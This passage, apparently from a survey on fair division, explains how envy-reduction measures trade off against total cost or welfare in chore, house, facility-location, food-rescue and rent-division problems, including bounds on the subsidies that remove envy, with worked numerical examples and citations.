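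### One item for each agent

In house allocation, each agent receives at most one item and some items can remain unused. The items have values instead of costs, so any loss from fairness is a fall in welfare, the total value agents receive. Researchers minimise the number of envious agents, the total envy or the largest envy of any agent.

The choice affects how much welfare is lost. Suppose four people each need an office. Two like only office A, two like only office B, and nobody likes the other three. Each person values an office they like at 1 and any other at 0. A person's total envy is then the number of people they envy, which is the measure Madathil, Misra and Sethia use.

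| Offices A and B | Welfare | Envious people | Total envy | Largest envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go to people who like them | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| One does and the other stays empty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both stay empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last option leaves somebody without an office. If everyone must have one, minimising the number of envious people or the total envy halves the welfare. Minimising the largest envy doesn't have to reduce welfare, because the first two options tie on that measure. But if there were a fourth unpopular office, minimising any of the three measures would mean giving everybody an office they don't like. That would lose all the welfare, so the price of fairness is infinite for each measure.

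*The Degree of Fairness in Efficient House Allocation*, which has a similar example, avoids the loss by looking for the least envy among the allocations with the highest welfare. Fast methods exist for minimising the number of envious agents or the total envy among these allocations, but whether one exists for the largest envy is an open question. Without the welfare requirement, minimising the number of envious agents when everyone must have a house is NP-hard, even if all values are 0 or 1. Much of the difficulty comes from deciding how to use the unpopular houses.

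If all values are 0 or 1 and there are no more houses than agents, some allocation has the highest possible welfare and also the fewest envious agents of any allocation that uses every house. This is not guaranteed if other values are allowed.

### Worst cases and ordinary instances

The infinite prices come from instances where some agents can do nearly all the work at almost no cost, and each of these agents finds different chores easy or is the only one of its kind. Few workplaces are like this. When people mostly agree on which chores are heavy, the cheapest allocation already has a substantial scaled total, and the limit of 1/t keeps the ratio for EF1 low. When they disagree and there are many chores, the cheapest allocation may already be free of envy, and very probably is if costs are random and independent. A worst-case price does not measure how often either situation occurs.

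The bounds also depend on scaling the costs, and a planner who counts hours or euros may have good reason not to scale them. In the original units, the cheapest EF1 allocation for Ana and Ben costs 12 and the cheapest allocation costs 10, a ratio of 1.2. Suppose Ben were a hundred times slower, so that his costs were 300, 400, 500 and 800. Ana could still do everything for 10, but EF1 would require Ben to do at least one chore. The cheapest EF1 allocation would give him y alone, for a total of 507. The ratio would then be about 51, although the price of EF1 for two agents with scaled costs is 5/4.

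## Finding the cheapest allocation within a limit on envy

Worst-case bounds cover every possible instance, but a planner usually has only one and can work out the cost of fairness for that instance. To do this, the planner sets a limit on the chosen envy score and looks for the allocation with the lowest total cost within that limit. Repeating the search with tighter limits shows how much each reduction in envy adds to the total cost.

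### Tracing the trade-off

The integer program for the least envy needs only a small change. The envy score E becomes a fixed limit instead of the quantity to minimise, and total cost becomes the objective. With the largest envy as the score, the search for Ana and Ben has three steps:

1. Without a limit, Ana does everything, for a total cost of 10 and an envy of 10.
2. With a limit just below 10, the lowest total is 12. Three allocations have this total, with envies of 4, 6 and 8, and the solver may return any of them. A second search, for the least envy at a total of 12, finds the one with an envy of 4, in which Ana does w, x and z.
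3. With a limit just below 4, the lowest total is 14. A second search finds the envy-free allocation, in which Ana does w and z. Envy can't fall any further, so the work ends here.

The undominated pairs of cost and envy are therefore (10, 10), (12, 4) and (14, 0). Each of the other thirteen allocations has at least as much cost and at least as much envy as one of these, and more of at least one. The undominated pairs form a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier. Operations researchers call finding the cheapest allocation within a limit on envy the ε-constraint method.

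The first 2 units of extra cost remove 6 units of envy, and the next 2 remove 4. If the figures are hours, the planner has to decide whether to add two hours to the total work so that Ana no longer works four hours more than she would in Ben's place. No formula can answer that, but it is a much more concrete question than whether fairness in general justifies a higher total cost.

A planner with a fixed budget can instead cap total cost and minimise envy. This gives the same three pairs. For example, a budget of 13 gives (12, 4).

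With whole-number costs, setting each new limit 1 below the last envy found will find every undominated pair of total cost and envy. A large problem may have thousands of these pairs, so a planner may prefer five or ten evenly spaced limits. Calculating the least possible envy first also helps, because no allocation can meet a limit below it.

The curve depends on the earlier choices about measurement. Scaling the costs shrinks Ana and Ben's curve to a single point, because their envy-free allocation is then also the cheapest.

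### Options that a weighted sum misses

Another common approach is to minimise

total cost + λ × envy

for several positive values of λ, the weight on envy. Each weight needs only one search, and the result is never dominated. Raising the weight never lowers the cost and never increases the envy, so the planner moves along the curve in one direction.

For Ana and Ben, the three options score 10 + 10λ, 12 + 4λ and 14. The first is lowest when λ is below 1/3, the second, (12, 4), when λ is between 1/3 and 1/2, and the third when λ is above 1/2. A planner who tried only weights of 0.25, 0.75 and 1 would miss (12, 4).

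Sometimes no weight works. Suppose two agents have these costs:

| | Chore 1 | Chore 2 | Chore 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Agent 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

If agent 1 does everything, the total cost and the envy are both 10. If agent 2 takes chore 1, the total cost is 13 and agent 1 has an envy of 6. If agent 2 takes chore 3 instead, the total cost is 14 and nobody is envious. The undominated pairs of total cost and envy are therefore (10, 10), (13, 6) and (14, 0). With a weight of λ on envy, the middle pair scores 13 + 6λ, which is below 10 + 10λ only if λ is more than 3/4, and below 14 only if λ is less than 1/6. No weight meets both conditions, so minimising the weighted sum never gives this allocation, but minimising total cost with an envy limit of 6, 7, 8 or 9 does.

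Someone with a firm budget of 13 would want (13, 6), even though one more unit of cost would remove all the remaining envy. But if the same chores come up every week, the agents could use the envy-free allocation three weeks out of four and let agent 1 do everything in the fourth. The total cost would still average 13 a week, but envy would average only 2.5. Some mixture of this kind always matches or beats any option that a weighted sum misses, so those options matter most for decisions that people make once, like where to build a hospital.

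### The cheapest EFX allocation

A fairness standard can take the place of a numerical limit, as in Deltl's search for the EFX allocation that costs the organiser least to deliver when all recipients value the goods alike. For goods, the test removes an item from the envied bundle, so the condition is

v(A_i) ≥ v(A_j without g) for all agents i and j and every item g in A_j,

where v is the shared value. (The formula displayed in the paper removes the item from A_i instead. This is a slip, because every allocation would then pass.)

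One of Deltl's examples has four regions after a disaster, eight large care packages worth 15 each and three small ones worth 10 each. The cost of delivering a bundle is its value multiplied by 0 for the first region, 1 for the second and third, and 2 for the fourth. With no fairness rule, the cheapest allocation would give everything to the first region and cost nothing. The cheapest EFX allocation gives the regions bundles worth 45, 45, 30 and 30, and costs 45 + 30 + 2 × 30 = 135.

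The packages are worth 150 in total, so the total cost is always 150, minus the value of the first region's bundle, plus the value of the fourth's. Under EFX, two bundles can't differ by more than the value of the most valuable item, here 15. Every EFX allocation therefore costs between 135 and 165. The cheapest one uses the whole permitted difference, although a more even division into 40, 40, 40 and 30 is possible for 140. Minimising cost under a fairness standard is likely to give a result close to the limit of what the standard allows.

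Finding the cheapest EFX allocation is NP-hard even for two agents. Deltl's proof represents each number in a Partition problem by an item of that value, and adds one worthless item. Delivery to the first agent is free. Delivery to the second costs as much as the item is worth, except that the worthless item costs slightly more than half the total value. The first agent must therefore get the worthless item if the cost is to stay within half the total value. Removing that item doesn't change the value of the first agent's bundle, so under EFX the bundle can't be worth more than the second agent's. The second agent must then receive at least half the total value, so a cost of half the total is possible only if the numbers split evenly.

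Even approximating the lowest cost is hard. For any factor ρ above 1, Deltl constructs cases with three agents in which the lowest cost is 1 if an even split exists and at least ρ if it doesn't. These cases again use worthless items, one free to deliver only to the first agent and another only to the second. A fast method with any guaranteed factor would therefore solve an NP-hard problem. This argument no longer works if costs are proportional to value, as in the disaster example, but even then no fast method can guarantee a factor below 4/3 unless P = NP.

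The problem is still manageable in some cases, such as when there are few agents and the values are small whole numbers, where Deltl uses dynamic programming. The idea is easiest to see with a fixed floor b for the value of the least valuable bundle, which Deltl uses in a related algorithm. The method hands out items from most to least valuable, and gives an agent another item only while that agent's bundle is worth b or less. Each agent's last item is its least valuable, so its bundle without that item is worth at most b. If every bundle ends up worth at least b, the allocation is EFX.

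In the disaster example, the floor is 30. A region with two large packages may take a third, which brings it to 45, but can then take no more. For each floor, a table records the lowest cost of reaching each combination of bundle values, and the cheapest result over all floors is the answer. With 20 items worth 100 in total, this takes about 400,000 steps for two agents but about a trillion for five.

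The problem is also easy when there are at least as many agents as items and every item has some value. If one agent had two items, another would have none and would still envy the first after either item was removed. So each item must go to a different agent, and a standard matching method finds the cheapest way to do that.

Deltl's results are purely theoretical and depend on the strong assumption that everyone values the items alike. This is reasonable for food parcels but not for chores that people dislike to different degrees. Most of the techniques also work for EF1 with small changes.

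### The cheapest Lorenz-optimal allocation

In *Generating Fair Solutions of Minimal Cost*, Bederina, Chaabane and Lust (2024) use cost only to choose among the fairest solutions. They call a solution Lorenz-optimal if no other solution Lorenz-dominates it, and look for the cheapest of these. Here the Lorenz vector lists running totals of the values that agents receive, starting from the lowest, so higher entries are better.

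Their example assigns four items to four agents. Each cell gives the item's value to the agent, followed by the organiser's cost of assigning it:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4 / 6 | 8 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 2 |
| Agent 2 | 8 / 5 | 6 / 4 | 5 / 1 | 2 / 5 |
| Agent 3 | 9 / 5 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 3 | 7 / 5 |
| Agent 4 | 3 / 5 | 6 / 6 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 6 |

The cheapest of the 24 assignments costs 12 and the cheapest Lorenz-optimal one costs 16, a third more. Adding each agent's largest envy to the comparison shows what the extra money buys:

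| Items of agents 1 to 4 | Values | Cost | Lorenz-optimal | Largest envy | Sum of envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 5, 4, 3 | 12 | No | 7 | 18 |
| 4, 3, 1, 2 | 1, 5, 9, 6 | 14 | No | 7 | 10 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 8, 5, 7, 3 | 16 | Yes | 3 | 8 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 8, 8, 7, 1 | 17 | Yes | 5 | 7 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 4, 5, 7, 6 | 18 | Yes | 4 | 9 |

If the planner measures the largest envy, the two approaches agree. Of the 24 assignments, the one that costs 16 has the least envy, and no cheaper one reduces the largest envy below 7. If the planner measures the sum, they can use an envy limit to find an option that the Lorenz search excludes. This assignment costs 14 and reduces the sum from 18 to 10, which is most of the possible reduction for half of the extra cost. However, it still gives agent 1 the item it values least, and a planner who thinks that unacceptable may prefer to rule it out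 from the start.

Bederina and colleagues propose a way to find the cheapest Lorenz-optimal solution without listing them all. The search starts from the cheapest solution of any kind and uses an integer program to check whether another solution dominates it. If so, the program returns a Lorenz-optimal solution, and the search moves on to the cheapest solution not dominated by any Lorenz-optimal one found so far. In the example, the check on the solution that costs 12 returns the one that costs 18. The cheapest solution not dominated by that one costs 16. No other solution dominates it, so the search can stop without finding the one that costs 17.

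For five agents, both approaches took a fraction of a second. With 20 agents and values from 1 to 60, the new search took an average of 23 seconds, compared with 347 seconds for the full list. With values from 1 to 10, the new search took 43 seconds for 60 agents and five and a half minutes for 100, while the full list took more than ten minutes for 60 agents. The advantage was larger when the agents had to choose a common set of items with limited total weight. With 40 items, 10 agents and values from 1 to 60, the new search took 1.5 seconds and the full list took 154 seconds.

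### Siting facilities

Research on where to put schools, clinics and depots gives some figures for how much equality can improve when total cost is allowed to rise. The usual aim is to place a fixed number of facilities to minimise the total distance from users to their nearest one. This tends to favour places where many people live, so users far from those places have to travel a long way.

Espejo, Marín and colleagues (2009), in *A comparison of formulations and solution methods for the minimum-envy location problem*, measure envy by rank. Each user ranks the possible sites, and a user who gets their third choice envies one who gets their first by 2. In one example, six users live along a road at kilometres 0, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 14, and two of these places will get a facility. The paper compares three plans by rank envy, and their distances are easy to add:

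| Aim | Facilities at | Total distance | Longest trip | Rank envy | Sum of all gaps in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total distance | 2 and 14 | **10** | 5 | 16 | 32 |
| Shortest longest trip | 4 and 14 | 12 | **4** | 21 | **30** |
| Least rank envy | 1 and 7 | 12 | 7 | **13** | 44 |

Minimising rank envy reduces the envy by 19% but adds 20% to the total distance. It also makes distances far more unequal, because the user at kilometre 14 now has to travel 7 kilometres instead of none. By rank, this user still does well, since the nearest facility is at their second choice of site. Espejo and colleagues explain that the user knew from the start that every other site was far away. This reasoning works better for another of their applications, in which an examiner chooses questions after asking the candidates to rank them, than for ambulances or clinics, where distance matters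 more than rank.

Users may not know how far everyone else has to travel. Blanco, Marín and Puerto's *Intra-facility equity in discrete and continuous 𝑝-facility location problems* (2024) therefore counts only envy between users of the same facility, such as patients who meet in a waiting room. It measures this envy as the gap between the users' travel costs, a form of cost disparity. Every user must still go to the nearest facility.

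They tested this on randomly generated maps. When facilities could only go on sites from a list, minimising this envy added less than 9% to total travel costs on average. The plans with the lowest travel costs had over 10% more envy than the minimum, which is a similar percentage. When facilities could go anywhere, minimising envy added more than 15% to travel costs, but the lowest-cost plans had over 70% more envy than the minimum.

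The larger gain comes partly from the way envy is measured. Suppose two users live 1 kilometre from a site and two others live 10 kilometres away. If all four use one facility there, the distant users envy the near ones. If the planner puts a second facility at the same site and sends the distant users to it, the envy disappears although nobody's journey is any shorter. Blanco and colleagues report that facilities tended to end up in the same place when the model allowed it. A planner who uses this measure should therefore also check the distances.

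Their problems were also hard to solve exactly. With 50 users and two facilities to place on listed sites, the best of their three integer programs took about nine minutes. With seven facilities, a different one did best but failed to finish within two hours in 40% of cases. When facilities could go anywhere, most cases with only 20 users and three facilities were too hard to solve.

Kong, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Extended p-median problems for balancing service efficiency and equality*, use a simpler score that works for thousands of users. They compare each user's distance with a threshold, usually the average distance in the plan with the lowest total distance, rather than with other users' distances. A user above the threshold has an envy equal to the square of the excess. With a threshold of 0.8 kilometres, a trip of 1 kilometre gives an envy of 0.04 and a trip of 1.6 kilometres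 gives 0.64. They minimise total distance plus a weight times total envy.

They tested the method on 17 maps, including four based on real areas of Henan province in China, with five different numbers of facilities for each. These are the average changes from the plans with the lowest total distance:

| | Mean distance | Standard deviation of distances |
|---|---|---|
| All maps, distance and envy together | +2.7% | −12.4% |
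| All maps, envy alone | +3.7% | −13.9% |
| Rural area with capacity limits, distance and envy together | +4.3% | −11.6% |
| Rural area with capacity limits, envy alone | +13.4% | −21.6% |

Most of the gain in equality required little extra travel. On average, the first 2.7% of extra distance reduced the spread by 12.4%, and the last 1% reduced it by only another 1.5 points. In one urban area with 20 facilities, the average trip rose from 787 to 821 metres while the standard deviation fell from 434 to 381. In the rural area, where people live in scattered clusters and each facility has limited capacity, minimising envy added much more distance.

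Kong and colleagues also traced the trade-off between average distance and variance on 13 smaller problems, by holding the average distance within a narrow range and minimising the variance. This took about four hours for a map with 105 possible sites and 324 groups of users. Almost all the plans from their weighted sum were undominated, but there may still be other useful plans that no weight would find.

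They compared their method with the older one of minimising the longest trip, which they consider too narrow because it takes only the worst-off user into account. Their figures don't always support this. On one map with 40 facilities, the older method's longest trip was 30% shorter than theirs and its average trip was less than 2% longer, although its standard deviation was 8% higher. A planner who cares mainly about the most remote users might well prefer that plan. Opening more facilities tended to reduce both the average distance and its spread, so a planner who can afford another site may get more equality that way than by rearranging the existing ones.

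These studies fix the number of facilities, so the plans differ only in users' travel. *On single-source capacitated facility location with cost and fairness objectives* (Filippi, Guastaroba and Speranza, 2021) considers a planner who pays for the facilities while users pay for their own journeys. Its two objectives are the planner's cost and the conditional β-mean, which is the average travel cost of the worst-off fraction β of users. The conditional β-mean is the ordinary average when β is 1 and the longest trip when β is very small. For the six users along the road and β = 1/3, it is the average of the two longest trips, which is 3.5 kilometres for either of the first two plans and 5 kilometres for the plan with the least rank envy.

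The conditional β-mean can't improve just because short trips get longer, as a measure of gaps can. It reflects both how far people travel and how unequally, so a separate envy score is unnecessary. Filippi and colleagues use a weighted sum to produce a small set of representative plans for the planner to choose from. This keeps the choice simple, but finding the plans that no choice of weight produces would require an envy limit or its equivalent.

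### Delivering rescued food

Food rescue organisations collect surplus food from shops and restaurants and deliver it to charities. They must decide how much each charity gets and which route each van takes. Nair, Rey and Dixit (2017), in *Fair allocation and cost-effective routing models for food rescue and redistribution*, argue that fairness matters most when there is far less food than the charities need.

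In *Exact and heuristic algorithms for finding envy-free allocations in food rescue*, Rey, Almi’ani and Nair (2018) look for the routes with the lowest travel cost that keep the allocation envy-free. They prove that this problem is NP-hard and solve it exactly with Benders decomposition, which splits it into two parts. One part proposes a partial solution, the other checks whether it can be completed, and each failure adds a constraint that rules out similar proposals. They also give a faster method that builds a solution step by step, then improves it with small changes. On real data from food rescue organisations, both methods found envy-free allocations at a reasonable cost.

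The trade-off with vans differs from the one in Deltl's disaster example, where each extra unit of value sent to a remote region raises the cost. Suppose a van has 20 crates for two charities on the same road, one 2 kilometres from the depot and the other 20. Serving only the near charity takes a round trip of 4 kilometres and leaves the far one with an envy of 20 crates. Serving both takes 40 kilometres, whether the far charity gets one crate or ten. The only undominated options, written as (kilometres, envy), are (4, 20) and (40, 0), because once the van goes to the far charity, splitting the crates equally adds no distance.

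This changes when vans are small or drivers have limited time, because a long trip leaves less time to collect and deliver other food. *The Humanitarian Pickup and Distribution Problem* studies a food bank in this position. Its vehicles have limited capacity and a maximum travel time, and it aims to divide the food fairly among welfare agencies while delivering as much as possible. A fairer division then means delivering less food in total, which is harder to justify to the agencies than a higher fuel bill.

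## Removing the remaining envy with payments

So far, the only way to reduce envy has been to move chores between agents, which usually raises the total cost. Payments can reduce envy while keeping the allocation with the lowest total cost, by compensating whoever does too much of the work.

### Envy after payments

Let p_i be the payment to agent i, which is negative if the agent pays. An allocation with payments is envy-free if

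c_i(A_i) − p_i ≤ c_i(A_j) − p_j for all agents i and j.

Each agent now compares bundles together with the money that comes with each one. This comparison assumes that costs are measured in money and that a euro offsets the same amount of cost however many euros an agent already has.

When Ana does all four chores, it costs her 10 and Ben nothing. She does not envy Ben if she receives at least 10 more than he does, and he does not envy her if she receives at most 20 more, because the chores would cost him 20. A subsidy of 10 to Ana from an outside party is therefore enough. Without one, Ben can pay her himself. Every euro he gives her increases the difference between what they receive by two euros, so any transfer from 5 to 10 removes the envy.

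After a transfer of 7, Ana's cost is 3 and Ben's is 7. Their envy-free allocation without money costs Ana 5 and Ben 9, so both do better with the payment. Together they save 4, because the chores cost 10 in total instead of 14.

### The reassignment test

Payments can't remove the envy from every allocation. Suppose Ana does w and x and Ben does y and z. Ben bears a cost of 13 and would bear 7 in Ana's place, so he envies her unless he receives at least 6 more than she does. Ana bears 3 and would bear 7 in Ben's place, so she envies him if he receives over 4 more than she does. No payments can leave both free of envy, because swapping their bundles would lower the total cost from 16 to 14.

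Halpern and Shah, in *Fair Division with Subsidy*, proved that this is the only obstacle. Payments can remove all envy exactly when no reassignment of the same bundles lowers the total cost:

Σ_i c_i(A_i) ≤ Σ_i c_i(A_σ(i)) for every reassignment σ,

where σ(i) is the agent whose bundle i would take over. Their proof is for goods, but Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2023), in *One Quarter Each (on Average) Ensures Proportionality*, point out that it also works for chores.

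Suppose first that some payments leave no envy. Rearranging the no-envy condition for i and σ(i) gives

c_i(A_i) − c_i(A_σ(i)) ≤ p_i − p_σ(i).

When we add this up over all agents, the right-hand side becomes zero, because every payment appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The reassignment therefore can't lower the total cost.

For the converse, draw an arrow from every agent i to every other agent j, with the weight c_i(A_i) − c_i(A_j). This is i's envy of j, except that it is negative if i prefers its own bundle. If the weights around some cycle had a positive sum, each agent on the cycle could take the next one's bundle, and the total cost would fall by that sum. An allocation that passes the test therefore has no such cycle. Now pay each agent the weight of the longest path that starts at that agent, meaning the path with the largest sum, and count staying put as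 a path of weight 0. One way to travel from i is to go straight to j and then follow j's longest path. Since going around a cycle never adds weight, i's longest path is at least as long as this route:

p_i ≥ c_i(A_i) − c_i(A_j) + p_j.

This is the no-envy condition again, so the payments work.

Payments can always remove the envy in a minimum-cost allocation, because reassigning its bundles cannot lower the total cost. A planner who allows payments can therefore choose the cheapest allocation first and deal with envy afterwards. The planner can also start from any other set of bundles and use a standard matching method to find the cheapest way to assign them.

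### The smallest payments

The longest paths also give the smallest possible subsidies. Adding up the no-envy conditions along a path from i to k shows that i's subsidy must exceed k's by at least the path's weight. Since k's subsidy can't be negative, no agent can receive less than the weight of its longest path. Finding all these paths takes roughly n³ steps.

Payments sometimes have to exceed every envy that existed beforehand, as in this example with three agents and two chores:

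| | Chore 1 | Chore 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent 3 | 8 | 8 |

Agent 1 does chore 1, agent 2 does chore 2 and agent 3 does nothing. Agent 2 envies agent 3 by 5 and needs a payment of 5. Agent 1 envies agent 3 by only 4, but a payment of 4 isn't enough, because agent 1 would then envy agent 2, who receives 5 for a chore that would cost agent 1 only 3. The longest path from agent 1 goes through agent 2 to agent 3 and has a weight of 1 + 5 = 6, so the smallest subsidies for agents 1, 2 and 3 are 6, 5 and 0.

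### Subsidies and transfers

A subsidy comes from outside, so every payment is zero or positive. Transfers move money among the agents and add up to zero. Adding the same amount to everybody's payment leaves every comparison unchanged, so either can be turned into the other. If Ana's subsidy is 10 and Ben's is 0, subtracting the average of 5 gives 5 and −5, the smallest transfer that removes the envy. Halpern and Shah note that applying this conversion to the smallest subsidies also minimises the most that anyone has to pay.

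Narayan, Suzuki and Vetta (2021), in *Two Birds With One Stone*, prefer transfers because they consider an outside sponsor unrealistic in most cases, while transfers need only the participants' consent. Transfers also make totals easier to compare, whereas a subsidy of 10 would bring Ana and Ben's combined cost after payment down to zero even though someone still has to do 10 units of work.

### Splitting a fixed bill

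Rent division is the best-known case of sharing out money and indivisible things together. A group of n people rents a flat with n rooms and must decide who gets which room and how much each pays towards a fixed total rent. An outcome is envy-free if nobody would rather have another person's room at that person's rent.

Suppose two people share a rent of 1,000:

| | Large room | Small room |
|---|---|---|
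| Cara's values | 700 | 300 |
| Dev's values | 600 | 400 |

The reassignment test applies here too, so the room assignment must have the highest total value. Cara therefore gets the large room, which gives a total of 1,100 instead of 900. Cara accepts a rent difference of up to 400 between the rooms, and Dev needs a difference of at least 200, so the large room's rent can be anything from 600 to 700.

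One rule for choosing within this range is to maximise the lowest utility, where a person's utility is the value they place on their room minus its rent. A rent of 650 does this, leaving Cara and Dev with a utility of 50 each. *Fair Rent Division* (Gangam, Taherijam and Vazirani, 2025) explains that Spliddit uses this rule and that a linear program can find the rents once the assignment is fixed. For Ana and Ben, the same rule would select the transfer of 5, which leaves each with a cost of 5.

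A manager can use this method to divide a fixed sum of pay along with n bundles of tasks. An envy-free outcome always exists, because raising or lowering all payments equally can reach any total. It may not exist if individual payments have limits. A landlord may insist on a minimum rent for the best room, or a tenant may have a maximum they can afford. Gangam and colleagues give fast methods that find an envy-free outcome within such limits or show that none exists. In their model, the most a tenant can pay may differ from room to room, for example because one costs more to heat.

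Tenants can manipulate rent division by misreporting their values. If Cara knew Dev's values and reported only 610 for the large room, the rule would set its rent at 605 instead of 650. According to *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (2024), no method that always produces envy-free rents can guarantee that every tenant does best by reporting honestly.

### How much money is needed

To compare problems, let one unit be the highest cost any agent has for a single chore. For Ana and Ben, one unit is 8, which is Ben's cost for z.

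If the allocation is already fixed and payments can make it envy-free, the subsidy needed can grow with the number of items. Halpern and Shah showed that m goods and n agents can require up to (n − 1)m units in total. This happens when one agent has everything and each of the others must be paid the full value of the goods.

Chores need less, because only agents who do some work ever need a payment. If agent i's longest path ends at agent k, the arrow from k back to i completes a cycle, whose weight can't be positive. It follows that

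p_i ≤ c_k(A_i) − c_k(A_k),

so i never needs more than its bundle would cost some other agent. Each chore accounts for at most one unit, which limits the total to m units. If all agents have the same costs and one of them does m chores that cost 1 each, it needs exactly m units.

If the planner may choose the allocation to keep payments low, the limit on total payments no longer depends on the number of chores. Halpern and Shah conjectured that n − 1 units in total are always enough for goods with additive values. Brustle, Dippel and colleagues proved this in *One Dollar Each Eliminates Envy* (2019), along with a limit of one unit per agent. Wu and colleagues extended both limits to additive chores in 2023. A lower total would not always be enough. If n identical agents share n − 1 chores that cost 1 each, at least one agent has nothing to do, and the others must be paid the full cost of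 their work, which adds up to n − 1.

The method for chores works in rounds, and every agent receives exactly one chore per round. Each round matches chores to agents so that the round's total cost is as low as possible. Dummy chores that cost nothing fill any shortfall in the first round. The allocation is EF1 even before any payments.

The proof limits the payments by exaggerating everybody's envy. Whenever another agent's chore from one round would cost agent k more than k's own chore from the next round, the proof lowers the first cost to equal the second. Payments that remove the exaggerated envy also remove the real envy. The allocation still passes the test, because each round's matching cost no more than any that used chores left for later. By the inequality above, agent i then needs a payment of at most k's cost for i's bundle minus k's cost for k's own bundle. In that difference,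 each of i's chores except the last counts for no more than k's own chore from the next round. These amounts cancel with the costs of k's own chores, leaving at most the cost of one chore.

The first round can give w to Ana and x to Ben, or the reverse, at a cost of 5 either way. The second round gives z to Ana and y to Ben. The subsidy is 0 or 2, depending on the first round, which is well below the limit of 8.

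However, the method's total cost is 14. It keeps payments low by spreading the work out, which can raise the total cost. If Ana and Ben had a hundred copies of each chore, giving them all to Ana would cost 1,000 and require a transfer of at least 500. The cheapest envy-free allocation without money would cost 1,400. Similarly, Narayan and colleagues proved that, for goods, guaranteeing more than 1/n of the highest possible total value may require transfers that grow in proportion to the number of goods.

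These are the highest total subsidies that may be necessary when costs are additive, except in the fourth row:

| Situation | Allocation | Total in units | Ten agents, 100 chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any allocation that passes the test, including the cheapest | Given | m | 100 |
| Chores | Chosen | n − 1 | 9 |
| Items that some agents like and others dislike | Chosen | n − 1 | 9 |
| Each extra chore adds a cost of 0 or 1 | Chosen | n − 1 | 9 |
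| Chores, with proportionality instead of envy-freeness | Chosen | n/4 | 2.5 |

*Optimal Subsidy Bounds for Goods and Chores* (Lu, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) proves the result for mixed items, such as a late shift that suits some employees and not others. The main difficulty is that small envies can add up along a path. Even an EF1 allocation of goods that passes the test can have a path of weight n − 1. The proof therefore combines chores with desirable items into packages worth at most one unit to anybody who wants them, and controls the paths directly. The paper also gives a shorter proof for chores alone.

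The fourth row comes from *Envy-Free Chore Allocation with Unit Subsidies under Negative Dichotomous Valuations* (Sarkar and Sadhukhan, 2026). "Negative dichotomous" means that an extra chore adds a cost of either 0 or 1, depending on what else the agent does. For example, a driver already going to a district may be able to make another stop there at no extra cost. Each agent needs a subsidy of either 0 or 1, and the allocation is EF1 before payments. Earlier work had shown only that a total subsidy of n(n − 1)/2 is enough, which is 45 for ten agents.

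The method starts from an envy-free allocation that leaves at most n − 1 chores unassigned, and gives each of those chores to a different agent. It then pays one unit to each agent who would otherwise become envious, including those who would envy someone else's payment.

This guarantee can conflict with Pareto optimality. Suppose two agents share four chores, and each agent's first two chores cost 1 each while any others are free. If both agents have chores, one of them has at least two and could take over the rest at no extra cost. The only Pareto-optimal allocations therefore give one agent everything, and that agent needs a subsidy of 2.

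For other costs that never fall when an agent takes on more, Dupré la Tour and Suzuki proved in *Subquadratic Subsidies for Nonnegative or Nonpositive Valuations* (2026) that the total payment needs to grow only slightly faster than n^1.5, whereas earlier limits for any number of agents grew as n². Their proof doesn't show how to find the allocation.

Most problems need a far smaller subsidy than the worst case. In 93% of the Spliddit problems, Halpern and Shah found that a total subsidy of one unit or less was enough. For goods with independent random values, Wu (2026) found in *Asymptotic Subsidies for Envy-Free Allocation* that the total subsidy depends on how many goods are left over after every agent has received an equal number. With 100 agents and 230 goods, it is typically around 70 units. With at least two randomly valued chores per agent, a large group very probably needs no subsidy.

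Finding the smallest subsidy is NP-hard when the planner can choose the allocation, because the subsidy is zero exactly when an envy-free allocation exists, and deciding whether one exists is itself NP-hard. *Computing envy-freeable allocations with limited subsidies* (Caragiannis and Ioannidis, 2020) shows that a fast method can get as close to the minimum as desired when the number of agents is fixed, but that even approximating it is hard when the number of agents can grow.

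If all agents have the same costs, every allocation passes the test, and each agent needs a subsidy equal to the difference between its own cost and the lowest cost any agent bears. The total subsidy is therefore smallest when that lowest cost is as high as possible. If three agents share chores that cost 1, 2, 3 and 10, loads of 3, 3 and 10 require a total subsidy of 7, while loads of 1, 5 and 10 require 13.

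### Payments when duties are unequal

When agents have different weights, each divides its cost after payment by its weight, as in the weighted test without money. If Ana works three days for every one of Ben's and does all the chores, a transfer of 2.5 is enough, because she then bears 7.5 and he bears 2.5, in line with their weights. A subsidy would still have to be 10, because Ben bears nothing and any cost left with Ana would make her envious. Subtracting 7.5 from Ana's payment and 2.5 from Ben's, in proportion to their weights, converts this subsidy into the transfer.

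In *Whoever Said Money Won’t Solve All Your Problems?*, Klein-Elmalem, Aziz and colleagues adapted the reassignment test to weighted goods by dividing each bundle's value by the weight of its original holder. The allocation with the highest total value can fail this version if values aren't additive. For chores with additive costs, the allocation with the lowest total cost still passes, because no bundle would cost another agent less than it costs its owner.

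If the planner can choose the allocation, values are additive and weights are whole numbers, the subsidy needed for goods is at most the sum of all weights minus the smallest, or 3 units for weights of 3 and 1. Weights that differ only slightly may require a subsidy that grows as n², even when all the goods are identical.

Proportionality needs less money, because agents don't compare their payments with anyone else's. In *Proportional and Pareto-Optimal Allocation of Chores with Subsidy*, Garg, Sharma and Wu (2025) showed that a subsidy of n/3 − 1/6 units is enough for chores with any weights, and that the allocation can also be Pareto-optimal. They consider it unclear whether an allocation can be both Pareto-optimal and envy-free with a subsidy that grows only in proportion to n.

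### When there is too little money

A planner with a small budget can choose an allocation that needs less money. The integer program then needs a variable for each payment and a limit on their sum. With 4 available for Ana and Ben, the cheapest solution has a total cost of 12. Ben does y, and Ana does the rest and receives all 4.

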